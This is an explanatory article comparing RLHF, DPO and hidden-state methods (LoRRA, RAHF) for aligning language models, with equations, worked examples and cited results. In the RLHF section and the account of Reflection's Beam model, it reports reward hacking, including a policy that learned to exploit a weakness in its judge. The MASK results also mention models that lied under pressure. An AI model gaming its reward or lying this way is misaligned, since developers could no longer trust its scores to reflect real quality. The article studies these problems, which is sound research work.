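# Aligning language models through their hidden states: representation engineering compared with RLHF and DPO

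## Reward models, direct preference training and hidden states

In preference alignment, developers adjust a language model to produce the kind of response people judge to be better. This follows pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce good example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons between responses to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Representation engineering instead works on the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes between its input and its output.

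The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, suppose a prompt $x$ asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a six-year-old. An annotator prefers response $y_w$, two plain sentences about air scattering blue light more than red, to response $y_l$, a correct paragraph about wavelengths and the fourth-power law. The label doesn't record how much better the plain answer is or why the annotator chose it.

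### The pair under RLHF

RLHF needs a rule that connects a choice between two responses with a score for each. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

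If the plain answer scores 1.2 and the technical one 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

The reward model is often the SFT model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability over the whole set of pairs:

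$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the sky pair, the loss is 0.31 with the scores above and would be 1.31 if they were swapped. Training therefore pushes the plain answer's score up and the technical answer's score down.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways in which people's preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another, and pairwise labels alone do not allow a developer to recover the different groups. A physics teacher, for example, might well have picked the technical paragraph. If a reward model gives each response a single number, that number can only be a compromise between the two annotators.

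With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the language model, which in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is the policy. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, set it out, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

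Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model from before this phase. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

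Because picking a token is a discrete step, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective. They use reinforcement learning instead, classically the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), with the penalty folded into the reward:

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the policy generates a new answer to the sky prompt, the reward model scores it at 1.2, and the policy's log-probability for it is 2 higher than the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the adjusted reward is $1.2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.0$.

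In this phase, the annotator's original pair influences the policy only through the reward model, whose errors also affect the policy. The policy can drift towards text that scores well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Increasing $\beta$ is the main way to limit this within the objective itself.

PPO keeps four models in use:

- the policy, which is the model in training;
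- the reference model, frozen, which supplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$;
- the reward model, also frozen by now, which scores responses;
- the value model, or critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a partial response.

PPO uses the value model because a single score for a whole response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. PPO compares the outcome with the value model's estimates and raises or lowers the probability of tokens accordingly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the reward model is used to train both the policy and the value function, so an error in the scores affects both. Running all these models uses memory and compute, which is one reason for developing simpler methods.

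### The pair under DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum is far too large to compute exactly. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

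$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

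This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score, which is why the paper's subtitle describes the language model as "secretly a reward model". Training uses the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs. It requires no separate reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text during training.

A calculation with invented numbers for the sky pair shows how the loss behaves. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and $\beta$ is again 0.1.

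| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer ($y_w$) | −42 | −40 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Technical answer ($y_l$) | −38 | −39 | −1 | −0.1 |

The difference between the implicit rewards is 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy equaled the reference and the difference was 0, so the policy has improved on this pair.

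Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that is larger the more the implicit rewards favor $y_l$. For the numbers in the table, the weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43\beta$. If the policy had moved the other way, to a difference of −0.3, the weight would be $0.57\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

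In the table, the trained policy still assigns the technical answer a higher log-probability than the plain one, −39 against −40, and would produce it about 2.7 times as often. The loss fell anyway because it measures movement away from the reference, which strongly favoured the technical answer. More training on the pair would reduce this preference, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, show that it can remain even in the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The optimal policy still favours the worse response whenever the reference's log-probability gap in its favour exceeds the true reward gap divided by $\beta$. Here the reference's gap is 4, so the optimal policy would favour the plain answer only if its reward were more than 0.4 higher. The result applies to both RLHF and DPO because they aim at the same optimum.

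In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Although the two methods share an optimum, they are not interchangeable. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. If that set contains no good answer of a certain kind, DPO gets no signal towards one, whereas PPO samples new responses throughout training and can find one. They also argue that DPO overfits more easily because it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the policy during training.

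### Hidden states and LoRA

RLHF and DPO both define their targets on the network's output, meaning the text and its probabilities. They change weights throughout the network, but neither loss specifies what the hidden states should be.

What happens in the middle is a long sum. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

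$$h^{(\ell)}_t = h^{(\ell-1)}_t + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}_1, \dots, h^{(\ell-1)}_t\big)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer, and $f_\ell$ covers both the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step after it. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The DPO loss uses probabilities computed from these scores.

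A model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, a common shape at about 7 billion parameters, produces 1,600 hidden states for a 50-token answer, or about 6.5 million numbers. DPO reduces the same answer to a single log-probability. The hidden states can also differ systematically between two conditions, such as a prompt that asks for a simple answer and one that asks for a technical one. Subtracting the dispreferred condition's hidden state from the preferred condition's gives a difference vector. If the difference vectors from many prompts point in roughly the same direction, researchers can measure hidden states along that direction or shift them along it.

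Changing the hidden states for good means changing the weights, and a common way of doing that cheaply is a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). Take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and replaces it in the computation with

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and only $A$ and $B$ receive training. (Implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant.) The number $r$ is the rank. It caps the number of independent directions in which the adapter can alter the matrix's output. With $d = k = 4{,}096$, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

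LoRA can be used with different training objectives. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports seven versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each trained with a rank-128 adapter and a different preference objective. In a reinforcement-learning run on the same base model, the KL penalty used the model with its adapter switched off as the reference, which avoided the need for a second copy of the weights. Using a small adapter therefore does not make a method representation engineering. Comparing a hidden-state method trained with LoRA to DPO that updates all the weights would mix the effect of the method with the effect of LoRA.

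### A target inside the model

When representation engineering is used to train on preferences, the training target is the model's hidden states rather than its output. Researchers first work out how the hidden states at certain layers differ between preferred and dispreferred behaviour. They then define target hidden states for each training text, typically the model's present ones shifted along that difference, and train an adapter until the model produces the targets on its own. The loss is the distance between the model's hidden states and these targets. The output text changes only as a result, and no term in the loss checks whether it changes in the way people prefer, so this has to be tested. RAHF, a method from December 2023, gets the difference from ordinary preference pairs, so it can be compared directly with RLHF and DPO.

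### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

The two classical methods have since become parts of longer pipelines. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of modern post-training. The reinforcement learning often uses no learned reward model. Where a program can check the answer, developers instead use what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic rule-based verifier.

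*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

The DPO stage uses 200,000 prompts. Unlike in the sky example, no annotator compared the two responses. For each prompt, the team took the preferred response from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the dispreferred one from a much weaker relative, Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming that the model being trained would learn from the contrast. A test on a 7-billion-parameter development checkpoint supports this assumption. Further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. With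 DPO, the score on a competition mathematics test (AIME 2025) rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the score on an instruction-following test (IFEval) fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The preferred responses raised the average only when paired with dispreferred ones, which is a fairly strong argument for keeping the dispreferred half of the data.

The reinforcement-learning stage then uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs check responses to the first three kinds, and a language model scores chat responses between 0 and 1. The algorithm builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. This comparison replaces PPO's value model. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, so they needed no reference model. They report that training stayed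 stable and did not over-optimise the reward.

The company Reflection used SFT and reinforcement learning to align Beam, its first open-weight model, released in 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained an "alignment teacher" for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, then later merged it with a second teacher trained for agentic work. The rewards came from programmatic checks, rubrics applied by a judge model, and generative reward models calibrated to human judgments.

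Reflection used a simple reward for factual questions, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an admission of ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right is above one half. Reflection had first tried a five-step scale that also graded how confidently the model answered, but dropped it after the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, which shows that reward hacking can still occur without a classical reward model.

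The training signals that the two developers describe for these stages are all based on text, which serves as examples to imitate, pairs to rank or responses to score. Neither developer describes using hidden states as targets. Two developers are a small sample, and others may train their models differently.

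## LoRRA: training an adapter to match target hidden states

RAHF takes its final training step from Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023). LoRRA uses two opposite prompts for a concept, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and does not need preference pairs. A developer measures how the model's hidden states differ between the two prompts, then trains a LoRA adapter to shift the hidden states by an enlarged version of that difference when neither prompt is present.

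### Reading vectors and contrast vectors

Zou and colleagues compared LoRRA with simpler methods that shift hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. One of these uses a reading vector, a single fixed direction for each layer. To find it, they run the model on a small set of texts, typically 5 to 128, and subtract the hidden states within pairs of texts. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The dot product of the reading vector with a new hidden state gives a score for the concept. Adding the vector to the hidden state pushes the model towards the concept, and a vector used this way is called a steering vector. The direction of the push is the same for every input, which Zou and colleagues suggest makes the reading vector a weaker means of control.

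A contrast vector is a difference vector computed afresh for each input by running the model on that input under both prompts. This adapts the shift to the input, but it requires extra computation every time the model answers, more than three times the usual amount in the reported experiments. When several layers are shifted at once, a change at layer 10, for example, alters what layer 13 computes, so a contrast vector calculated in advance for layer 13 no longer fits. The method therefore starts at the earliest target layer and recomputes the contrast vector for each later one.

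LoRRA computes contrast vectors only during training, and the adapter learns to reproduce their effect. *Representation Tuning* instead trains fixed honesty vectors into the weights of Llama-2-13b-chat, using a loss based on cosine similarity.

### The algorithm, step by step

LoRRA freezes the model $M$, adds adapters to a set of layers $L^e$, and trains them with a loss that compares hidden states at a set of target layers $L^t$. The training data is a general collection of instructions and responses. For truthfulness, Zou and colleagues used Alpaca, a public dataset whose responses aren't labeled as true or false.

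Suppose an instruction $q$ asks for the capital of Australia and its response $a$ is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." LoRRA processes this example as follows.

1. Attach LoRA adapters to the layers in $L^e$, giving a second version of the model, $M^{\mathrm{LoRA}}$. This happens once, before the loop over the data.
2. Pick a set of prompt templates at random from those available.
3. Build three texts from the example. The neutral text $x$ contains the instruction and response alone. The positive text $x^+$ adds "Give a truthful answer" after the instruction, and the negative text $x^-$ adds "Give an untruthful answer". The response is the Canberra sentence in all three.
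4. At each target layer $l$, compute the contrast vector from the frozen model. Here $R$ is the function that returns a model's hidden states at a given layer:

$$v_l^c = R(M, l, x^+) - R(M, l, x^-)$$

5. Run the adapted model on the neutral text to get its present hidden states, $r_l^p = R(M^{\mathrm{LoRA}}, l, x)$.
6. Set the target hidden states:

$$r_l^t = R(M, l, x) + \alpha\, v_l^c + \beta\, v_l^r$$

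7. Mask out every position before the response, using a mask $m$ of zeros and ones.
8. Add the remaining distance to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} \leftarrow \mathcal{L} + \big\| m\,(r_l^p - r_l^t) \big\|_2$$

The optimizer then updates the adapters to reduce this loss. The update does not change the contrast vector or the target, because both come from the frozen model. An adapter can affect only its own layer and later ones, so at least one adapter must be at or before a target layer.

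The mask is needed because the three texts have different prompts. Their response tokens are identical, so the hidden state for "Canberra" in one text has a direct counterpart in the other two. Training uses existing responses, so the model doesn't generate any text.

In the target formula, $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The last term, $\beta v_l^r$, lets the developer add a fixed reading vector, but for truthfulness Zou and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 5$. A made-up example with hidden states of just two numbers shows how far the target is from the original state. Suppose the hidden state for "Canberra" is (1.0, 2.0) in the neutral text, (1.1, 2.0) in the positive text and (0.9, 2.1) in the negative text. The contrast vector is (0.2, −0.1), and the target is (1.0, 2.0) + 5 × (0.2, −0.1) = (2.0, 1.5). The adapter has no effect at the start, so the model's hidden state is initially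 1.12 from the target. The truthful prompt moved the first number by only 0.1, but the target moves it by 1.0, so LoRRA trains the model to go well past the state that the prompt produces.

Zou and colleagues attached small adapters, of rank 8, to the attention query and value matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they used every second layer from 10 to 18, because later layers were unstable. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used every third layer from 10 to 37. Training was short, with 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, or at most 1,280 examples. They describe the method as fully unsupervised, although they chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with known answers.

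After training, a developer can add $BA$ to the original weight matrix. The model then runs at its original speed, as *LoRA* (2021) reported for this kind of adapter.

### Results on truthfulness

Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 format, the model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to any false one. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat, which date from 2023 and are small by current standards. One baseline was a variant of ActAdd, an earlier steering method that takes the difference between two prompts' hidden states at the last token.

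| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

LoRRA raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the smaller model and 11.6 on the larger. This is about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain, though Zou and colleagues call the two methods' performance similar. LoRRA clearly beat the fixed reading vector, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

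Prompting the models to be more truthful did not improve accuracy. This is a little surprising, because LoRRA gets its training signal from such prompts. One plausible explanation is that the subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the effect of receiving an extra instruction, and $\alpha$ then enlarges what remains.

The 13B model's average accuracy on three standard question-answering benchmarks rose during LoRRA training. None of the baselines trains on preferences, so the results do not show whether RLHF, DPO or plain SFT would have done better from the same starting model.

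A second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores a model's progress as well as its immoral and power-seeking actions. The prompts told the model to play either a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. Over 30 games, training the 7B model towards the moral character lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and left its game reward almost unchanged, at 19.4 against 19.5. Training it towards the immoral character raised its immorality score to 110.0. With the 13B model, training towards the moral character lowered the immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, but training towards the immoral one raised it only to 97.6.

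### The concept has to be there already

LoRRA builds its targets entirely from the model's own hidden states, so the adapter receives no outside information about which statements are true. If the model processed the response identically under both prompts, the contrast vector would be zero, the target would equal the current hidden state, and there would be nothing to learn. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, states that the whole field assumes the model already represents the concept researchers want to control.

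A more likely failure is that the two prompts produce a difference in something other than the intended concept. Zou and colleagues saw a similar problem with reading vectors. When they used only a few texts, the texts sometimes differed in a superficial feature, PCA picked up that feature, and accuracy fell.

LoRRA also makes an assumption about how the model stores the concept. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's methods to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions, or nearly so, in a model's hidden states. The paper finds much stronger support for the weak form, that this is true of some concepts, than for the strong form, that it is true of all. LoRRA assumes less than a reading vector does, because its contrast vectors can point in different directions for different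 inputs. But with $\alpha = 5$ it still assumes that going five times as far along a difference gives more of the same concept and little else.

Chat models seem to meet these requirements reasonably well for honesty. Zou and colleagues used a reading vector to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest when it processed a statement, and the vector classified more than 90 percent of new examples correctly. That alone is modest evidence, since the vector might detect the wording of the instruction. On TruthfulQA, a better test, the 70-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy rose from 29.9 percent to as much as 69.8 percent when they picked answers by a truthfulness reading vector instead of by the model's answer probabilities. Reading vectors from three sources of text gave broadly similar results. The model's hidden states evidently contained information about truth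 that its answer probabilities did not reflect.

A model is truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes, even when it is mistaken. TruthfulQA measures only truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately by first asking a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else. LoRRA raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 6.6 percent and that of Llama-2-13B by 13.1 percent, compared with 12.2 and 8.8 percent for a system prompt asking for honesty. Both models still lied in some cases. Andy Zou advised on these experiments, so a faulty implementation is less likely, but the test was not fully independent.

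Researchers have also found a usable honesty direction in a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the model's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. None of these methods is LoRRA, so the result supports the assumption that honesty has a usable direction more than it supports LoRRA's training method.

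A developer could try the same approach with prompts that ask for "the answer people would prefer" and "the answer people would reject", but it is much less clear what these prompts would pick out. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RAHF, uses a preference instruction that lists 14 qualities for a response, including helpful, truthful, harmless, interesting, agreeable and specific. These qualities can conflict. An agreeable answer to someone with a false belief may not be truthful, and a more specific explanation of why the sky is blue may be worse for a six-year-old.

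Measurements of preference data also suggest that people's preferences depend on several qualities. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940, and that none of length, refusals or similarity separated the two groups by itself. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) subtracts the hidden states of rejected responses from those of chosen ones and applies PCA, much as Zou and colleagues do for a reading vector. But it keeps many of the resulting directions, treats each as a separate reward, and combines them to fit differences between people's preferences that a single direction could not capture.

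*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested more directly whether a simple probe can find preference in hidden states. On a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters, a linear probe picked the preferred of two replies 61.5 percent of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both figures are far below the 90 percent for honesty, but the tasks are not directly comparable. The honesty probe detected an instruction that the researchers had given, while Kirin's probes predicted the choices of human annotators, who often disagree. The result comes from one preprint about one small model with an unusual architecture, but it gives little reason to expect that a short prompt would produce a clean "preferred" direction.

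The problem is probably worse for a model without alignment training. Even for truthfulness, Zou and colleagues found that the signal stayed strong through the middle and late layers of the 7B chat model but often weakened in the later layers of its base version, which had only pretraining. Liu and colleagues argue that LoRRA suits single concepts the model has already learned, and that a model without alignment training first needs explicit information about what people prefer. RAHF therefore trains on preference pairs before extracting difference vectors. Its tests include LoRRA without that step as a baseline.

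## How RAHF turns preference pairs into an adapter

RAHF (Representation Alignment from Human Feedback) has three stages. First, Liu and colleagues fine-tune one or two copies of a model on preference pairs, so that the hidden states reflect the difference between better and worse responses. Next, they run the fine-tuned copies on a text and subtract hidden states to get difference vectors. Finally, they train a LoRA adapter on the original model to shift its hidden states along those vectors, as LoRRA does, after which the fine-tuned copies are no longer needed.

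The method has two variants, which differ mainly in the first stage. RAHF-SCIT (single model with contrastive instruction tuning) fine-tunes one model to respond well under one instruction and badly under another. RAHF-Dual fine-tunes two models, one on the preferred responses and one on the dispreferred ones.

Liu and colleagues changed their data between the first version of the paper (December 2023) and the ACL 2024 version. The later version starts from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and takes its preference pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. It uses one part of UltraFeedback for the first stage and a separate part to train the adapter. The settings below come from this later version.

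### One model under two instructions

SCIT puts one of two instructions before each prompt. The preferred instruction begins "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant" and lists the 14 qualities mentioned earlier. The dispreferred instruction begins "You are a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and lists roughly the opposite qualities, such as useless, fabricated, boring and vague. If a question makes no sense, the good assistant should explain the problem, while the bad one should answer anyway and give false information if necessary.

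Each preference pair provides two training examples. The better response goes with the preferred instruction and the worse response with the dispreferred one. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) introduced this idea as Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). HIR treats following an instruction as reaching a goal, and it uses feedback to replace the original instruction with one that the response did fulfil. For example, if the instruction asks for a correct answer and the response is wrong, HIR changes the instruction to ask for a wrong answer. Developers can then train a model on poor responses without a reward model.

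To write down SCIT's objective, let $p$ be the instruction that matches a response $r$, let $p^*$ be the opposite instruction, and let $q$ be the user's prompt. Define

$$P^+ = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid p, q), \qquad P^- = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid p^*, q)$$

Training maximises

$$\sum_{(p,q,r)} \left[ P^+ + \log \frac{\exp(P^+)}{\exp(P^+) + \exp(P^-)} \right]$$

The plus sign means that the instruction matches the response. For a dispreferred response, $P^+$ is therefore its log-probability under the "bad assistant" instruction.

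The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second becomes more familiar after dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(P^+)$:

$$\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(P^+ - P^-)\big)} = \log \sigma(P^+ - P^-)$$

SCIT uses the same logistic comparison as the reward-model loss and DPO. DPO compares two responses to one prompt, whereas SCIT compares two instructions for one response. SCIT's comparison also has no factor $\beta$ or reference model.

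By Bayes' rule, $\sigma(P^+ - P^-)$ is also the probability that the response came from the matching instruction, if both instructions were equally likely beforehand. The second term therefore trains the model to classify responses by instruction, based on how probable each response is under the two instructions.

Here is how this looks for the sky pair, again with invented log-probabilities:

| Response | Matching instruction | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | $\sigma(P^+ - P^-)$ | Loss from second term |
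|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Preferred | −40 | −41 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Technical answer | Dispreferred | −39 | −38.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model already assigns both the plain answer and the technical answer a higher probability under the "good assistant" instruction than under the "bad assistant" one. This is reasonable even for the technical answer, which is correct and polite. But the annotator rejected that answer, so training raises its probability under the "bad assistant" instruction relative to the good one. After enough such examples, the meaning of the two instructions depends more on the preference data and less on their original wording.

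The table also shows that SCIT never compares the plain answer with the technical one. The preference determines only which instruction each response gets. If both responses are poor, the better one still becomes an example of a good assistant's work. DPO avoids this because it uses only the comparison between the two responses.

The first version of the paper defines $P^+$ and $P^-$ in the objective as probabilities, without the logarithm. The objective could hardly work as written, because the probability of an entire response is usually so close to zero that the second term would stay near $\log 0.5$ however the model changed. It therefore makes sense to read $P^+$ and $P^-$ as log-probabilities.

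It is also unclear whether the experiments used the first term, $P^+$ on its own, which amounts to a supervised training loss. According to the appendix, SCIT used the HIR baseline's settings but omitted that loss. This matches the first version of the paper, where the objective contains only the comparison. The later version adds the term to the objective but keeps the sentence about omitting it. Either Liu and colleagues added the term to their experiments without updating the appendix, or the formula includes a term they didn't use. The second seems somewhat more likely, because the appendix describes the actual training runs.

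Omitting the supervised term affects what the model learns, because the comparison depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −40 and −43 give a loss of 0.049, and so do −90 and −93, though the model in the second case is far less likely to produce the response. The supervised term would penalize that drop. Without it, the main protection is a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues apply under both instructions to keep the fine-tuned model near its starting point. Its coefficient in the HIR settings is only 0.001. They also use the penalty because the final stage adds difference vectors from the fine-tuned model to hidden states of the original model, which is more stable if the two models stay close.

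### Two models instead of two instructions

RAHF-Dual uses plain supervised fine-tuning in its first stage. Liu and colleagues split the preference pairs into a set of preferred responses, $D_h$, and a set of dispreferred responses, $D_l$. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each:

$$\pi_{\text{good}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(q,r) \in D_h} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid q)$$

$$\pi_{\text{bad}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(q,r) \in D_l} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid q)$$

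These objectives contain no instruction or comparison. Both models train for two epochs in batches of 128 examples at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the same settings as the preferred-SFT baseline. The good model is therefore an ordinary preferred-SFT model, and RAHF-Dual adds the bad model, the subtraction and the adapter.

The "bad" model learns to imitate responses that lost a comparison, but many of these may still be decent answers. If it were trained on pairs like the sky example, it would learn to give accurate but overly technical explanations. Both models also learn whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as the general form of a helpful reply.

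### Reading the same response twice

In the second stage, both variants process a text made up of an instruction, a prompt and a response. Write $A_{p,\pi,\ell}$ for the hidden states of model $\pi$ at layer $\ell$ over the response tokens, when the text begins with instruction $p$. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ now standing for the preferred and dispreferred instructions, SCIT's difference vectors are

$$v_\ell = A_{p^+,\pi,\ell} - A_{p^-,\pi,\ell}$$

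and those of RAHF-Dual are

$$v_\ell = A_{p^+,\pi_{\text{good}},\ell} - A_{p^-,\pi_{\text{bad}},\ell}$$

RAHF takes the difference between two sets of hidden states computed on the same response, rather than subtracting the hidden states of the dispreferred response from those of the preferred one. In SCIT, one model processes the response under two instructions, while RAHF-Dual uses two models, each with its own instruction.

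Subtracting one response from the other would not give usable targets for individual tokens. Suppose the plain answer begins "Air scatters" and the technical one "The intensity". The first difference would compare "Air" with "The" and mostly reflect those two words. Once the plain answer ended, there would be nothing to subtract from the rest of the technical one. Liu and colleagues call such differences "unexplainable" and therefore use a single response, as LoRRA does, so that only the instruction and, in RAHF-Dual, the model differ.

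The preference labels therefore affect the vectors only through the weights of the first-stage models and do not appear in the difference formulas.

The two variants do not measure quite the same thing. RAHF-Dual's difference vector can be split into two parts:

$$v_\ell = \big(A_{p^+,\pi_{\text{good}},\ell} - A_{p^-,\pi_{\text{good}},\ell}\big) + \big(A_{p^-,\pi_{\text{good}},\ell} - A_{p^-,\pi_{\text{bad}},\ell}\big)$$

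The first part is the effect of changing the instruction within the good model. The second is the difference between the two models when they process identical text. SCIT has only the first kind of effect. The second part contains what the models were trained to learn about preference, but also any accidental differences from the separate training runs. The first stage of RAHF-Dual uses no instructions, so the first part depends on how the model already responded to this kind of instruction.

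### Fitting the adapter

The third stage uses LoRRA's loss, with difference vectors from the fine-tuned models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = \big\| A_{p,\pi_{\text{LoRA}},\ell} - \big(A_{p,\pi_{\text{base}},\ell} + \alpha\, v_\ell\big) \big\|_2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{LoRA}}$ is the model with its adapter and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the same model without it.

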